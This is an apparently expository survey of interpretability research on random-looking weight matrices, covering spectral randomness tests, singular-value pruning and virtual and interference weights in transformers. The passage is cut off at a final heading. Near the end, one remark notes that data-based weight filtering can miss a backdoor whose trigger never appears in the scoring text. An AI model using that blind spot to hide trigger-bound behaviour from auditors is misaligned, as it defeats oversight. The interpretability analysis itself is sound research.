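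The difference was smaller in full models than in this extreme case, probably because many layers have adapters and fine-tuning requires only modest changes. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers and tested them on images in unfamiliar styles, freezing A gave accuracies 3 to 6 percentage points higher than freezing B on three datasets. For text summarization, the advantage was about half a point or less.

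In their measurements, the trained B matrices were similar across runs on the same task, even when A started from different random values. This similarity does not show that B is independent of A, because they compared the matrices using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores any invertible mixing of B's columns. Two B matrices can therefore count as the same even if each works only with its own A.

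Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026), in *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, tested the choice of frozen factor more carefully. They took the frozen factor from either the strongest or the weakest singular vectors of the pretrained matrix. On a task that required a fixed output format, with r = 2, a model with one billion parameters produced the right format in 77% to 78% of cases with A frozen and in 58% to 65% with B frozen. Training both factors gave 80%. Freezing A still did better when A was random, and when the models with B frozen had at least as many trainable parameters as those with A frozen.

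The lead usually shrank when r was above 8. On a question-answering task, it also disappeared by the end of a training run four times as long, so some of the lead may come from faster learning. On the format task, it remained after 16 times as much training.

Adapters work better with the trainable part after the random one, because a random B limits the output to very few directions. Random transformers instead favour training the layers before the random interior. That interior is wide, but it has to compare the right tokens, and only the layers before it can arrange that.

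### Restating the claim

For a matrix R with U before it and V after it, the output for an input x is VRUx. Replacing R with R′ changes the output by

V(R′ − R)Ux

The change is harmless if it is zero, or small enough, for the inputs that occur. Whether it is harmless depends on both U and V, so a network can become dependent on R even if every layer after R stays random. The claim should therefore be that a detailed task can use a particular random matrix only if something around the matrix fits it, which can be an earlier layer, a later layer, both together, a prompt or a set of scales. Coarse features that nearly every random matrix transmits in the same way are an exception.

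This makes it harder to interpret weights in isolation. Zhong and Andreas warn that inspecting parameter matrices without studying a model's behaviour on natural data "may be fundamentally limited" as a way to understand what it has learned. Their networks are an extreme case, because training never changed the interior. The same random interior could add numbers with one set of embeddings and balance parentheses with another, and you couldn't tell which by inspecting its 25 million weights. Running the model on real inputs shows which small subspace the embeddings use.

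## Can an essential random matrix be recognised from its own weights?

No test of a matrix's own weights can establish whether a network needs it, because one network may depend on a random matrix identical to one that another network does not use. However, researchers can often find in the weights the structure that training added. In several language models, removing the directions with this structure does the most damage, which is the best reason to think that the models can do without the random-looking remainder.

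### Comparing a trained matrix with a random one

Let R have m outputs and n inputs, with n no larger than m, and let its entries be independent with mean zero and variance σ²/m. As R grows with the ratio n/m fixed, its singular values ν approach the Marchenko-Pastur density

P(ν) = m√((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πnσ²ν)

between the two edges

ν± = σ(1 ± √(n/m))

The density is zero outside the edges. With σ = 1, the edges are the limits given earlier, which are 0 and 2 for a square matrix. Only the variance of the entries matters, so uniform and Gaussian starting values give the same curve.

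To test a trained matrix, researchers compute its singular values, estimate σ, and treat values beyond the edges as signs of learning. The law requires independent entries, so it does not apply to every random matrix in a network. Hayase, Collins and Karakida point out in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* that the scores computed from random query and key matrices are not independent. The product of two random square matrices, for example, has singular values up to about 2.6, and comparing them with the usual edge of 2 would wrongly suggest learning.

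*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) added finer tests for randomness. Neighbouring singular values of a random matrix repel each other, so very small gaps between them are rare, and the entries of its singular vectors look like draws from a Gaussian distribution. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10, the gaps in the second hidden layer matched the prediction for a random matrix, and so did most of the singular vectors. The exceptions were the vectors with the largest singular values. Thamm and colleagues concluded that most of the matrix holds no relevant information.

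### Outliers and what the network uses

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied the method to the language models BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). In all three, the attention-output matrices stayed close to the law, while the query matrices departed further from it. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* also describes attention-output weights as unusual because their distribution remains mostly Gaussian throughout training.

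An outlier could be a by-product of training with no function, so Staats and colleagues compared the weights with the vectors that enter each matrix. They computed the eigenvectors of those vectors' covariance, which are the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary independently. For each input direction in the weight matrix's singular value decomposition, they recorded the overlap, meaning its largest dot product with any of these eigenvectors. In BERT's 768 dimensions, a random direction would typically have an overlap of about 0.11. In the first MLP matrix of one BERT layer, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for directions with singular values beyond either edge and was much lower for those between the edges. An attention-output matrix in Pythia had no outliers and negligible overlap.

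They also sorted each matrix's singular values by size, set one tenth of them to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured the rise in perplexity, a score that is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the largest tenth caused a large rise for every type of matrix. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even in a purely random square matrix, the largest tenth of the singular values accounts for 31% of the output's average squared length and the smallest tenth for less than 0.1%. Removing the largest tenth would therefore do more damage even if the network used every direction equally.

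The results for the smallest singular values are more convincing. Pythia's MLP matrices had outliers below the lower edge as well as above the upper one, and removing the smallest tenth of the values did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths, although it took away the weakest signals. This is the main finding of the version of *Small Singular Values Matter* published at NeurIPS in 2025. Zeroing the singular values that break the law raised perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk, and the outliers at both ends overlapped with directions in the data. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) reports something similar for the matrices that convert between vectors and words. Their smallest singular values belong to the directions that produce attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their content.

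Pruning experiments support the same conclusion by removing the values that obey the law. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* reports removing 30% to 50% of the parameters of vision transformers with less than a 1% loss in accuracy. Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues found that pruning raised the accuracy of small fully connected networks. But they pruned during training, so the other layers could adjust to each removal. Their result does not show that a finished network can do without the same values.

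### What the attention-output result leaves open

Staats and colleagues found that Pythia's attention-output matrices were less sensitive to removal than the other types, as their random appearance would suggest. Mason-Williams and colleagues, however, found that replacing a whole attention-output matrix in Pythia-1B lowered accuracy by about 5 points on average, nearly as much as replacing the query, key and value matrices did. The models and measures differ, but both results could be correct. If a network uses all the directions of a matrix about equally, no single tenth of them is very important, even if the matrix as a whole is.

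A random-looking spectrum does not show that a matrix is still close to its starting values either. Multiplying R by a rotation changes its entries but not its singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* includes a possible example. The attention-output matrix in one Pythia layer overlapped clearly with directions in the data after 1,000 training steps, then later lost much of that overlap. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* finds that in GPT-2 and LLaMA models, the relative sizes of the singular values settle early in training while the matrices continue to change. Measuring how far a matrix has moved requires a copy of its starting values.

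### Choosing where to cut

Pruning by this method requires an estimate of the upper edge. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) compared two ways to estimate it in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*. One matches the middle of the spectrum to the Marchenko-Pastur law, and the other smooths the spectrum before fitting the curve. They model each trained matrix as a signal plus random noise and score a threshold by how closely the singular vectors whose values exceed it should align with those of the signal.

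The theory behind the score also gives the weakest signal that can produce an outlier. Suppose training adds θuvᵀ to a random square matrix with σ = 1, where u and v have length 1. This change sends the input v to θu. The sum has an outlying singular value only if θ is above 1. That value is θ + 1/θ, and the squared cosine between the corresponding output direction and u is 1 − 1/θ².

| Strength of the learned change, θ | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with the learned direction |
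|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 2 (no outlier) | about 0 |

A change with θ = 0.9 produces no outlier, but it alters the response to v by almost as much as the random matrix contributes, because the random matrix sends v to a vector of length about 1. Removing everything below the edge would remove this change too. The formula also assumes that training adds only a few such directions. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) works out the spectrum when the number of directions grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. How training produces such low-dimensional structure is still an open problem, according to *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026).

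Nishikawa and colleagues tested three kinds of image network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two methods usually gave similar thresholds. In the second layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, one method kept 95 of the 512 singular values and the other kept 112. Truncating every layer of a small convolutional network gave an accuracy of 76.3% with either method, and 76.4% with the better-scoring method for each layer.

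Across different numbers of retained singular values, the score's average correlation with test accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.93. This is only modest support for the score, because two quantities that both rise as a matrix keeps more of its singular values would correlate anyway. The model also defines the noise as the part without predictive information, so the experiments compare cutoffs for the singular values and do not test whether later layers have come to rely on the noise.

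### Networks that need their random-looking parts

Staats and colleagues ran that test in an appendix to the preprint of their paper. They trained networks in the lazy regime, in which the weights stay very close to their random starting values, by multiplying each network's final scores by 15 before converting them to probabilities and dividing the loss by 15². Tiny changes in the weights then had large effects on the predictions, so the network could learn without its weights changing much.

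They trained an ordinary and a lazy version of the same network, with three hidden layers of 512 units, on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network reached 53% accuracy and the lazy one 44% (chance is 10%). They then removed the smallest singular values from all three hidden layers. Removing 20% hardly affected the ordinary network but significantly reduced the lazy network's accuracy. As more were removed, the lazy network continued to lose a larger share of its accuracy, until both networks were close to chance at 90%.

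In a random square matrix, the smallest 20% of singular values account for less than 1% of the output's average squared length. In the first layer, which has six times as many inputs as outputs, they account for about 10%. Much of the damage may therefore have come from the first layer, but Staats and colleagues do not report the layers separately.

In their second test, Staats and colleagues trained two networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10, freezing the first two layers of one at their random starting values. The ordinary network reached 53.5% accuracy and the one with frozen layers 46%. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of both networks until 80% of their total was gone. The ordinary network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance.

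The frozen matrices contained only noise, so no spectral test could distinguish them from noise. Yet the network could not do much better than guessing without them. Staats and colleagues concluded that layers after a lazily trained matrix can depend strongly on small details of its signal, which compression can easily destroy.

The comparison does not isolate co-adaptation, though. Unlike a random matrix, a trained one can concentrate much of the sum of its singular values in a few large ones. If the smallest values go first, removing 80% of the sum from a random 512-by-512 matrix leaves only about 49 directions, so the cut also destroys a lot of information about the image. Retraining the later layers on what remained would show how much of the lost accuracy came from missing information and how much from a mismatch with those layers. Retraining would probably restore accuracy to well above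 chance, because even 49 random measurements of an image carry some information about its class.

In fine-tuned networks too, the effect of removing singular values depends on whether they are removed before or after training. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of its singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy unchanged within the variation between runs, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They infer that fine-tuning stores information in the corresponding directions. But the rest of the network could also have adapted to the values these directions had before fine-tuning, and removing them first lets it adapt without them. Fine-tuning can also rebuild what was removed beforehand. Separating these explanations would require restoring the directions to their values from before fine-tuning, instead of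 setting them to zero.

### Looking at the change instead of the matrix

Thamm and colleagues had already argued that no information was hidden in the random-looking part of the lazy networks they studied. Restoring the second hidden layer of a milder lazy network to its starting values lowered accuracy only from 50.4% to 42.3%. They inferred that the layer might have learned very little, and that what it had learned was too small to affect the spectrum of the full matrix. They therefore subtracted the starting matrix and analysed only the difference, Δ, which in their networks had a random bulk and a few strong directions that encoded relevant information.

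If the starting values were saved, subtracting them from the trained weights is a better way to find what a matrix has learned. But the difference, Δ, cannot show whether the network needs the starting matrix itself. In a frozen layer, Δ is exactly zero even when removing the layer would reduce the network to guessing. The fall from 50.4% to 42.3% measures only what the network loses without Δ.

Thamm and colleagues also give an example in which a matrix contains a great deal of learned information without deviating from the law. Suppose a teacher network has random weights, and a student network of the same shape learns to reproduce its outputs. If the student succeeds perfectly by copying the teacher's weights, all of its matrices are full of learned information, but they still pass every test of randomness because the teacher's matrices do. According to Thamm and colleagues, the tests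 work for image classifiers because those networks learn rules that fit into a few directions.

### Neither matrix alone reveals the task

R's weights alone cannot show whether R is essential. A network in which V fits R uses R, but setting V to zero produces a second network with the same R that does not use it. Any test that uses only R's weights gives the same result for both networks, so it is wrong about one of them.

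Examining V instead may not help either. Let R be a rotation drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions, so that multiplying it by any fixed rotation leaves its distribution unchanged. Let the task T also be a rotation, chosen independently of R. The matched reader is V = TR⁻¹, as in the earlier two-dimensional network, and three steps show that V is independent of T.

1. R⁻¹ is also uniformly random, because inverting every rotation leaves the uniform distribution unchanged.
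2. For any fixed T, multiplying R⁻¹ by T gives another uniformly random rotation.
3. V therefore has the same distribution whatever T is, which is what independence means.

So I(R; T) = 0 and I(V; T) = 0, but VR = T. Even with unlimited computing power, an investigator could learn nothing about the task from either matrix alone, but could recover it by multiplying the two.

This case closely resembles encryption with a one-time pad, which adds a random key to the message letter by letter. In two dimensions, the angle of V is the angle of T minus the angle of R, modulo 360 degrees, so R acts as the key and V as the encrypted text.

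A one-time pad is secure only if nobody uses the key twice, and networks often use the same R more than once. If two matrices read the output of the same R, then V₁ = T₁R⁻¹ and V₂ = T₂R⁻¹. R cancels in the product V₁V₂⁻¹ = T₁T₂⁻¹, which shows how the two tasks are related without requiring R. In a transformer, the query, key and value matrices of a layer all read the same vectors, so comparing them can reveal structure that none of them shows alone.

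### Why the method partly succeeds

Most tasks do more than rotate their input. Write T as USWᵀ, where S contains the singular values, U the output directions and W the input directions. If R is still a uniformly random rotation, the matched reader is

V = TR⁻¹ = US(RW)ᵀ

RW is uniformly random and independent of T, so V contains no information about T's input directions. But V has exactly the same singular values and output directions as T, just as the factors 3 and 1 were unchanged in the two-dimensional example.

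A spectral test can therefore detect learning in V if the task amplifies a few directions much more than the rest. This happens often enough for the method to be useful.

If R is a random Gaussian matrix instead of a rotation, the test can also produce a false alarm. For a square R and a task that is a rotation, V = TR⁻¹ is still independent of T, because multiplying a Gaussian matrix by a rotation does not change its distribution. But V's singular values are the reciprocals of R's, which at a width of 1,000 range from about 0.5 to on the order of 1,000. The outliers contain no information about the task and come only from the directions that R transmits most weakly. Training with noise or stopping early would make them smaller, but some could still exceed the Marchenko-Pastur edge.

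### Which changes of basis a network allows

In the proof, no operation comes between R and V. Real networks have other operations between their matrices, and these limit how much one can rewrite a pair without changing what the network computes.

| Place in the network | Changes that preserve its function | Can a single matrix's singular values change? |
|---|---|---|
| Value and output matrices of one attention head | Any invertible matrix and its inverse | Yes |
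| Query and key matrices of one head, without rotary position encoding | Any invertible matrix and its inverse transpose | Yes |
| Query and key matrices with rotary encoding in every dimension | A rotation and rescaling within each pair of dimensions | Yes, but less freely |
| Residual stream with suitable normalization | Any rotation | No |
| The two sides of a ReLU | Reordering units and scaling them by positive numbers | Yes, through scaling |

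Attention products allow the most freedom. A head's scores depend on its query and key matrices Q and K only through QᵀK. If A is any invertible matrix of the head's size, replacing Q with AQ and K with A⁻ᵀK (where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹) leaves this product unchanged. If Q = USWᵀ, choosing A = S⁻¹Uᵀ turns the query matrix into Wᵀ, whose singular values are all 1. The head works exactly as before, but the factor S has moved into the key matrix. The query outliers that Staats and colleagues found therefore depend on how the model happens to represent its function, since an equivalent head can have none.

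Training usually moves the structure less freely than this. With very small gradient steps, no weight decay and no rotary encoding, the difference QQᵀ − KKᵀ stays constant within a head. Any growth in QQᵀ is then matched by the same growth in KKᵀ, so both matrices show signs of learning. The Adam optimizer rescales its steps and so does not guarantee this balance, but the balance suggests why looking at one matrix can work in practice. Rotary encoding, which Pythia and Llama use, rotates pairs of query and key entries according to each token's position. In the dimensions it affects, it also limits the possible changes to those that commute with the rotations.

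In the residual stream, the limit comes from normalization. Llama divides each vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it, and a rotation doesn't change that size. But Llama also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which does not commute with a rotation, so one must first merge the scales into the matrices that read the stream, and this can change those matrices' singular values. Models that also subtract the average of a vector's entries require a similar adjustment to the matrices that write to the stream. BERT applies its learned scales to the stream itself, so one generally cannot rotate its stream without adding matrices to the skip connections.

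A ReLU between a random matrix and its reader leaves far fewer ways to conceal their relationship. Reordering the units or doubling their inputs has the same effect before the ReLU as after it, but a rotation does not, because it mixes positive and negative values before the ReLU discards the negative ones. For example, rotating the vector (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation then turns into (0.71, 0.71). The reader can still depend on the random matrix, as in the MNIST networks, but an arbitrary rotation cannot conceal that dependence.

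### Random rotations in working language models

QuaRot, a compression method that Ashkboos and colleagues published in 2024, uses these freedoms deliberately. It stores a language model's weights and activations with 4 bits per number, which allows only 16 values. This is difficult because a few coordinates of the residual stream are often much larger than the rest. If one coordinate is 100 and the others are around 1, the evenly spaced values from −100 to 100 are about 13 apart, so the others all round to the same value.

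QuaRot multiplies the stream by a random rotation whose entries differ only in sign. In 4,096 dimensions, this spreads the value of 100 over every coordinate, adding or subtracting about 1.6 in each. The largest coordinate is then around 5, so the 16 values can be about 0.7 apart. QuaRot merges the rotation into the matrices that write to the stream and its inverse into those that read from it, so the model computes the same function as before, apart from rounding.

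Inside the MLP, QuaRot cannot merge a rotation into the preceding matrix because a nonlinearity follows that matrix. QuaRot therefore applies the rotation after the nonlinearity, while the model runs, and merges only the inverse into the next matrix.

Two copies of a model with different random rotations would behave identically, but a matrix moved from one copy to the other would read or write along the wrong directions. The Marchenko-Pastur test could not detect this mismatch because corresponding matrices in the two copies have the same singular values.

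A uniformly random rotation would also defeat the test that Thamm and colleagues apply to singular vectors, because it makes the entries of any direction in the stream look Gaussian, including the directions that training amplified most. The rotation would preserve the overlap with activations that Staats and colleagues measure, since the activations rotate together with the weights. But measuring that overlap requires running the model on data.

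## Does the product of adjacent matrices show what the network does?

Multiplying adjacent matrices can show what they do together when neither shows it alone. The product does not depend on the arbitrary basis in which one matrix passes signals to the next. If no nonlinearity separates the matrices, the product is exactly the map they compute. But when many signals share a few dimensions, the product also contains large entries that are useless or harmful, and researchers have needed data to identify them.

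### Virtual weights

In the two-dimensional network, the product VR is diag(3, 1) for any rotation R, if V has adapted to it. Elhage and colleagues apply the same idea to transformers, including to layers that are far apart, because a later layer can read what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream unless something in between cancels it.

Suppose one unit writes to the stream along a direction w, and a later unit reads from it along a direction r. If the first unit has activation a, it adds a(r·w) directly to the second unit's input. The number r·w is the virtual weight between them. Multiplying the later layer's reading matrix by the earlier layer's writing matrix gives all the virtual weights between the two layers.

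Rotating the stream turns r and w together, so their dot product stays the same. As with VR, any invertible change of basis between the two matrices cancels in their product, but a change of basis at either end does not. So if one end of the product is the residual stream, the entries still depend on the stream's basis. To get entries with a fixed meaning, researchers have to extend the product until both ends are units such as input tokens, neurons or next-token scores (logits).

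The shortest such product is W_UW_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix. In a transformer with no layers, this product is the whole model, and at best it approximates how often one token follows another. Elhage and colleagues report that in larger models it still seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

### The two products in an attention head

An attention head has four matrices, which form two products. One is the query-key product that determines the attention scores, written here as W_QᵀW_K. The value matrix W_V compresses the vector at each attended position, and the output matrix W_O writes the result into the stream, so these two matter only through W_OW_V. In a one-layer model, adding the embedding and unembedding gives two tables whose rows and columns are tokens:

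query-key: W_Eᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)W_E

value-output: W_U(W_OW_V)W_E

The first table gives the attention score between any two tokens, excluding the effect of position. The second shows how much attending fully to one token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

Elhage and colleagues read meaningful patterns directly from the largest entries. One pair of tables raises the score of "nes" when the current token is "K" and "Israel" appeared earlier, which helps spell "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. They also summarized each value-output table by its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative, whereas a head that copies tokens should have mostly positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. The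 products therefore showed learned structure without any data, though Elhage and colleagues caution that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying.

The tables are hard to use in full. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has some 2.5 billion entries. The entries also act in combinations that the head cannot control separately. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". The attention depends on "keep" and the current token, while the effect of attending depends on "keep" and the next token, so the same entry from "keep" to "bay" that helps after "keep … at" does harm after "keep … in".

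### Why products contain unwanted weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe a tiny network that has to double two features but has only one dimension to carry them. If the features have strengths x₁ and x₂, which are never negative, the network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and output ReLU(2h) and ReLU(−2h). Multiplying the writing and reading matrices gives

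| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 2 | −2 |
| To output 2 | −2 | 2 |

The input (1, 0) correctly gives (2, 0), because the ReLU changes the second output from −2 to 0. But the input (1, 1) gives (0, 0) instead of (2, 2).

The entries of −2 have no effect if the two features never occur together, but cause errors if they do. If the task were to output twice the amount by which one feature exceeds the other, the same entries would be essential. The product is identical in all three cases, so nobody could tell from it alone whether its negative entries are harmless, harmful or necessary.

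An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because signals share too few dimensions. Olah and colleagues studied these weights in a network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions with a matrix W and reconstructs them with Wᵀ. Without compression, WᵀW could be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With only 20 dimensions, WᵀW has rank at most 20 and cannot equal the 100-by-100 identity, so many of its off-diagonal entries are nonzero.

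They trained a second network with different random starting weights and a different sample of data. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Products can therefore still depend on the particular training run, even though the arbitrary basis has cancelled.

Useful and interference weights can overlap in size, so researchers cannot always remove interference by ignoring every entry below some size. The overlap appeared in a more complicated network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random pattern of connections to learn. Olah and colleagues chose the settings to resemble patterns seen in a real language model, but some of the resemblance was lost when the network was trained to convergence. They present the work as preliminary, and it is better evidence that such overlap can happen than of how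 common it is.

### Multiplying out a whole transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) reports the most direct test of whether virtual weights show what a trained transformer does. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on English text and code. It has 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalization and offsets so the products would be exact.

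The MLP's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a transcoder to replace them. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using a larger set of features, in this case 4,096, with only a few active at a time. Its predictions are imperfect, but adding back the error at each token makes the expanded model reproduce the original exactly.

They then multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores.

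| Connection | Number of heads | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to next-token scores | – | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions to features | – | 21.0 million |
| Features to next-token scores | – | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions to next-token scores, through attention | 4 | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through attention | 4 | 83.9 million |
| Query-key scores between tokens or positions | 4 | 104.9 million |

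There are about 331 million virtual weights in total, over 100 times the number of original parameters, so training could not set them independently. The direct connections between tokens alone account for 16.8 million, but the embedding and unembedding matrices that determine them have only 2.1 million entries. Changing one entry of either matrix changes thousands of virtual weights, including many that would ideally stay the same.

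Some large weights are therefore likely to arise by chance. In 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.06, but the largest cosine between one token's direction and 4,096 random ones is usually about 0.22.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The researchers scored each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that connects a source directly to the score of token j, effectiveness is

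½w² E[s²p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source (1 if the source is a token that is present) and p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. The average is over text.

A large weight can have a tiny effect if its target is never plausible. A weight that adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 30% contributes 0.42 to the average when its source is present. A weight twice as large, acting on a token with a probability of 0.01%, contributes only 0.0008, about 500 times less.

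Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the weight is removed. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, so a positive value means that the model predicts better with the weight than without it. If the weight adds an amount a to the score of a token with probability p, removing it changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᵃ)) + a if that token is correct

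log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᵃ)) otherwise

For a = 2 and p = 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.70 when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.30 when it is not. If those values held in every case, the weight would help on average only if its target were correct more than 15% of the time. A positive weight towards a token that is never correct can only raise the loss.

### Large weights with and without a use

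An example of such harm occurs when the model predicts the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective direct weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, after "T", which follows "IN" more often.

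The transcoder cannot have caused this result, because the direct path from tokens to next-token scores does not use it. Both ends of the path are ordinary vocabulary items and the product is exact, so the problem is in the product itself rather than in a poor choice of features.

The composite map is the sum of all the paths, including the nonlinear ones, so the product along one path does not determine the prediction, even when that product is useful. In the "ACETYLCHOLINE" example, the direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score, so the top entry of any one product would give the wrong answer.

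Separate paths can also cancel. One feature in the model responds mainly to newlines in code, though its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. It also receives position information through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, and the two add up to a roughly constant amount, so those weights don't show that the feature tracks position. The weights that matter most are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding strongly to whitespace other than newlines. Attention supplies the signal that the text is code.

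Some large weights are still easy to interpret. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest positive weights go to the East Asian full stop and to byte tokens that begin Chinese characters, while the strongest negative weights include " European" and " fran". Most of these connections make sense, and ranking them by effectiveness or helpfulness barely changes the list. But another feature, which responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, has its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, where they are ineffective and harmful. The results therefore show that size is an unreliable guide, but they do not justify dismissing virtual weights.

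A person reading these lists judges which connections are plausible from their own knowledge of language. That works for Chinese characters, and it makes "utions" after a capitalized "IN" look suspicious. It works less well for connections such as "Israel … K → nes", which look like noise to anyone who has never heard of the Knesset, and it may not work at all for features whose meaning is unclear.

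### Removing the ineffective weights

Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Effectiveness is a better guide than size to which weights are helpful, but only for the most effective weights. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, and within each type of connection they were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. At moderate levels of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

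Many weights have little effect on the loss. The researchers removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 45% of them raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of guessing every token with equal probability, so removing 70% of the weights lost about 0.2% of this improvement. Removing the same number of weights in order of size, smallest first, raised the loss much more.

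But 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, 17 times as many parameters as the original model has. Keeping only 1%, which roughly matches the original's parameter count, hurt performance badly. The small matrices are hard to read partly because they store the same computation in so few weights.

Measuring helpfulness leads to a similar conclusion. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average effect. This alone is weak evidence, because measurement error would make about half of a set of useless weights look helpful. But tens of percent of all the weights, or tens of millions, have an effect clearly above zero. Many of these contribute very little. An estimated 2.4% of all virtual weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the measured help, and 13.6% account for 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they may not predict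 the effect of removing many together.

The researchers doubt that a better ranking would make this expanded model much sparser. They suspect that they need different units at the ends of the products. For example, if many tokens behave alike because they belong to the same language or part of speech, a few connections between groups might replace thousands between individual tokens. Multiplying the matrices makes the basis between them irrelevant, but researchers still have to choose the units at the ends.

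Filtering by effectiveness also gives up one of the main advantages of studying weights. If a backdoor's secret phrase never occurs in the text sample used for scoring, weights used only when it appears will score zero, and the filter will remove them along with the useless ones. Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights probably matter less for alignment than useful ones, but consider the question open. They also mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, a connection that is irrelevant to ordinary text could matter to an attacker.

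### Nonlinearities, normalization and depth

A nonlinearity between two matrices can make their product misleading even without interference. Let R send a number x to (x, −x), and let V add the two entries. Then VR = 0, but with a ReLU between them the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), or |x|. Different inputs activate different units, so one product cannot describe the layer for all inputs.

In a transformer, multiplying matrices together is therefore exact only between one nonlinearity and the next. The products can show which neurons in one MLP directly affect those in a later one, but not the effects that go through neurons in between. Attention is easier to handle. Elhage and colleagues run the model, record how much each position attends to every other, and hold those amounts fixed. The outputs of an attention-only model are then a linear function of its input tokens, apart from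 normalization, but this function applies only to the inputs for which the amounts were recorded.

Researchers can also merge most of layer normalization, including its learned scales, into the neighbouring matrices. The remaining step divides the vector by its standard deviation, which varies between inputs. This multiplies everything the layer reads at that position by the same number, so the relative sizes of the virtual weights into that layer don't change. But as Elhage and colleagues note, paths through different sets of layers are no longer easy to compare, because each set rescales its signals differently.

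Each added layer multiplies the number of products. In an attention-only transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, a signal can pass through any one of the heads in a layer or bypass them all. That gives 13 choices per layer and about 23 trillion paths. Many of these paths may be negligible, but showing that requires measurement. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that paths in which one head passes on information moved by another had little effect on the loss, and they speculated that such paths would matter more in larger models.

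One way to avoid MLP nonlinearities is to replace the parts of the model that contain them. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) inserts transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features. The connections through the MLPs and the value-output products then become strictly linear, so the effect of each feature can be calculated without a linear approximation. But these parts must be trained on the model's activations, and they may not reproduce its computation exactly.

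Interference probably remains in larger models too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. The researchers suspect that these are interference weights, but they have not confirmed this by measuring the weights' effect on the loss, which took a lot of compute even in a one-layer model. They expect similar interference in products of the pieces that parameter decomposition produces.

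## How should the components of a random-looking matrix be judged?

Researchers should judge a component of a random-looking matrix by how the network's output changes when they remove or replace it, because the component's weights alone can't show whether the rest of the network uses it. Parameter decomposition applies part of this standard by splitting weight matrices into pieces and testing the pieces by removing them from the working network. Its main experiments use toy models and ordinary language models, so we can only predict how it would treat a random matrix that a network depends on.

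### Components that add up to the network

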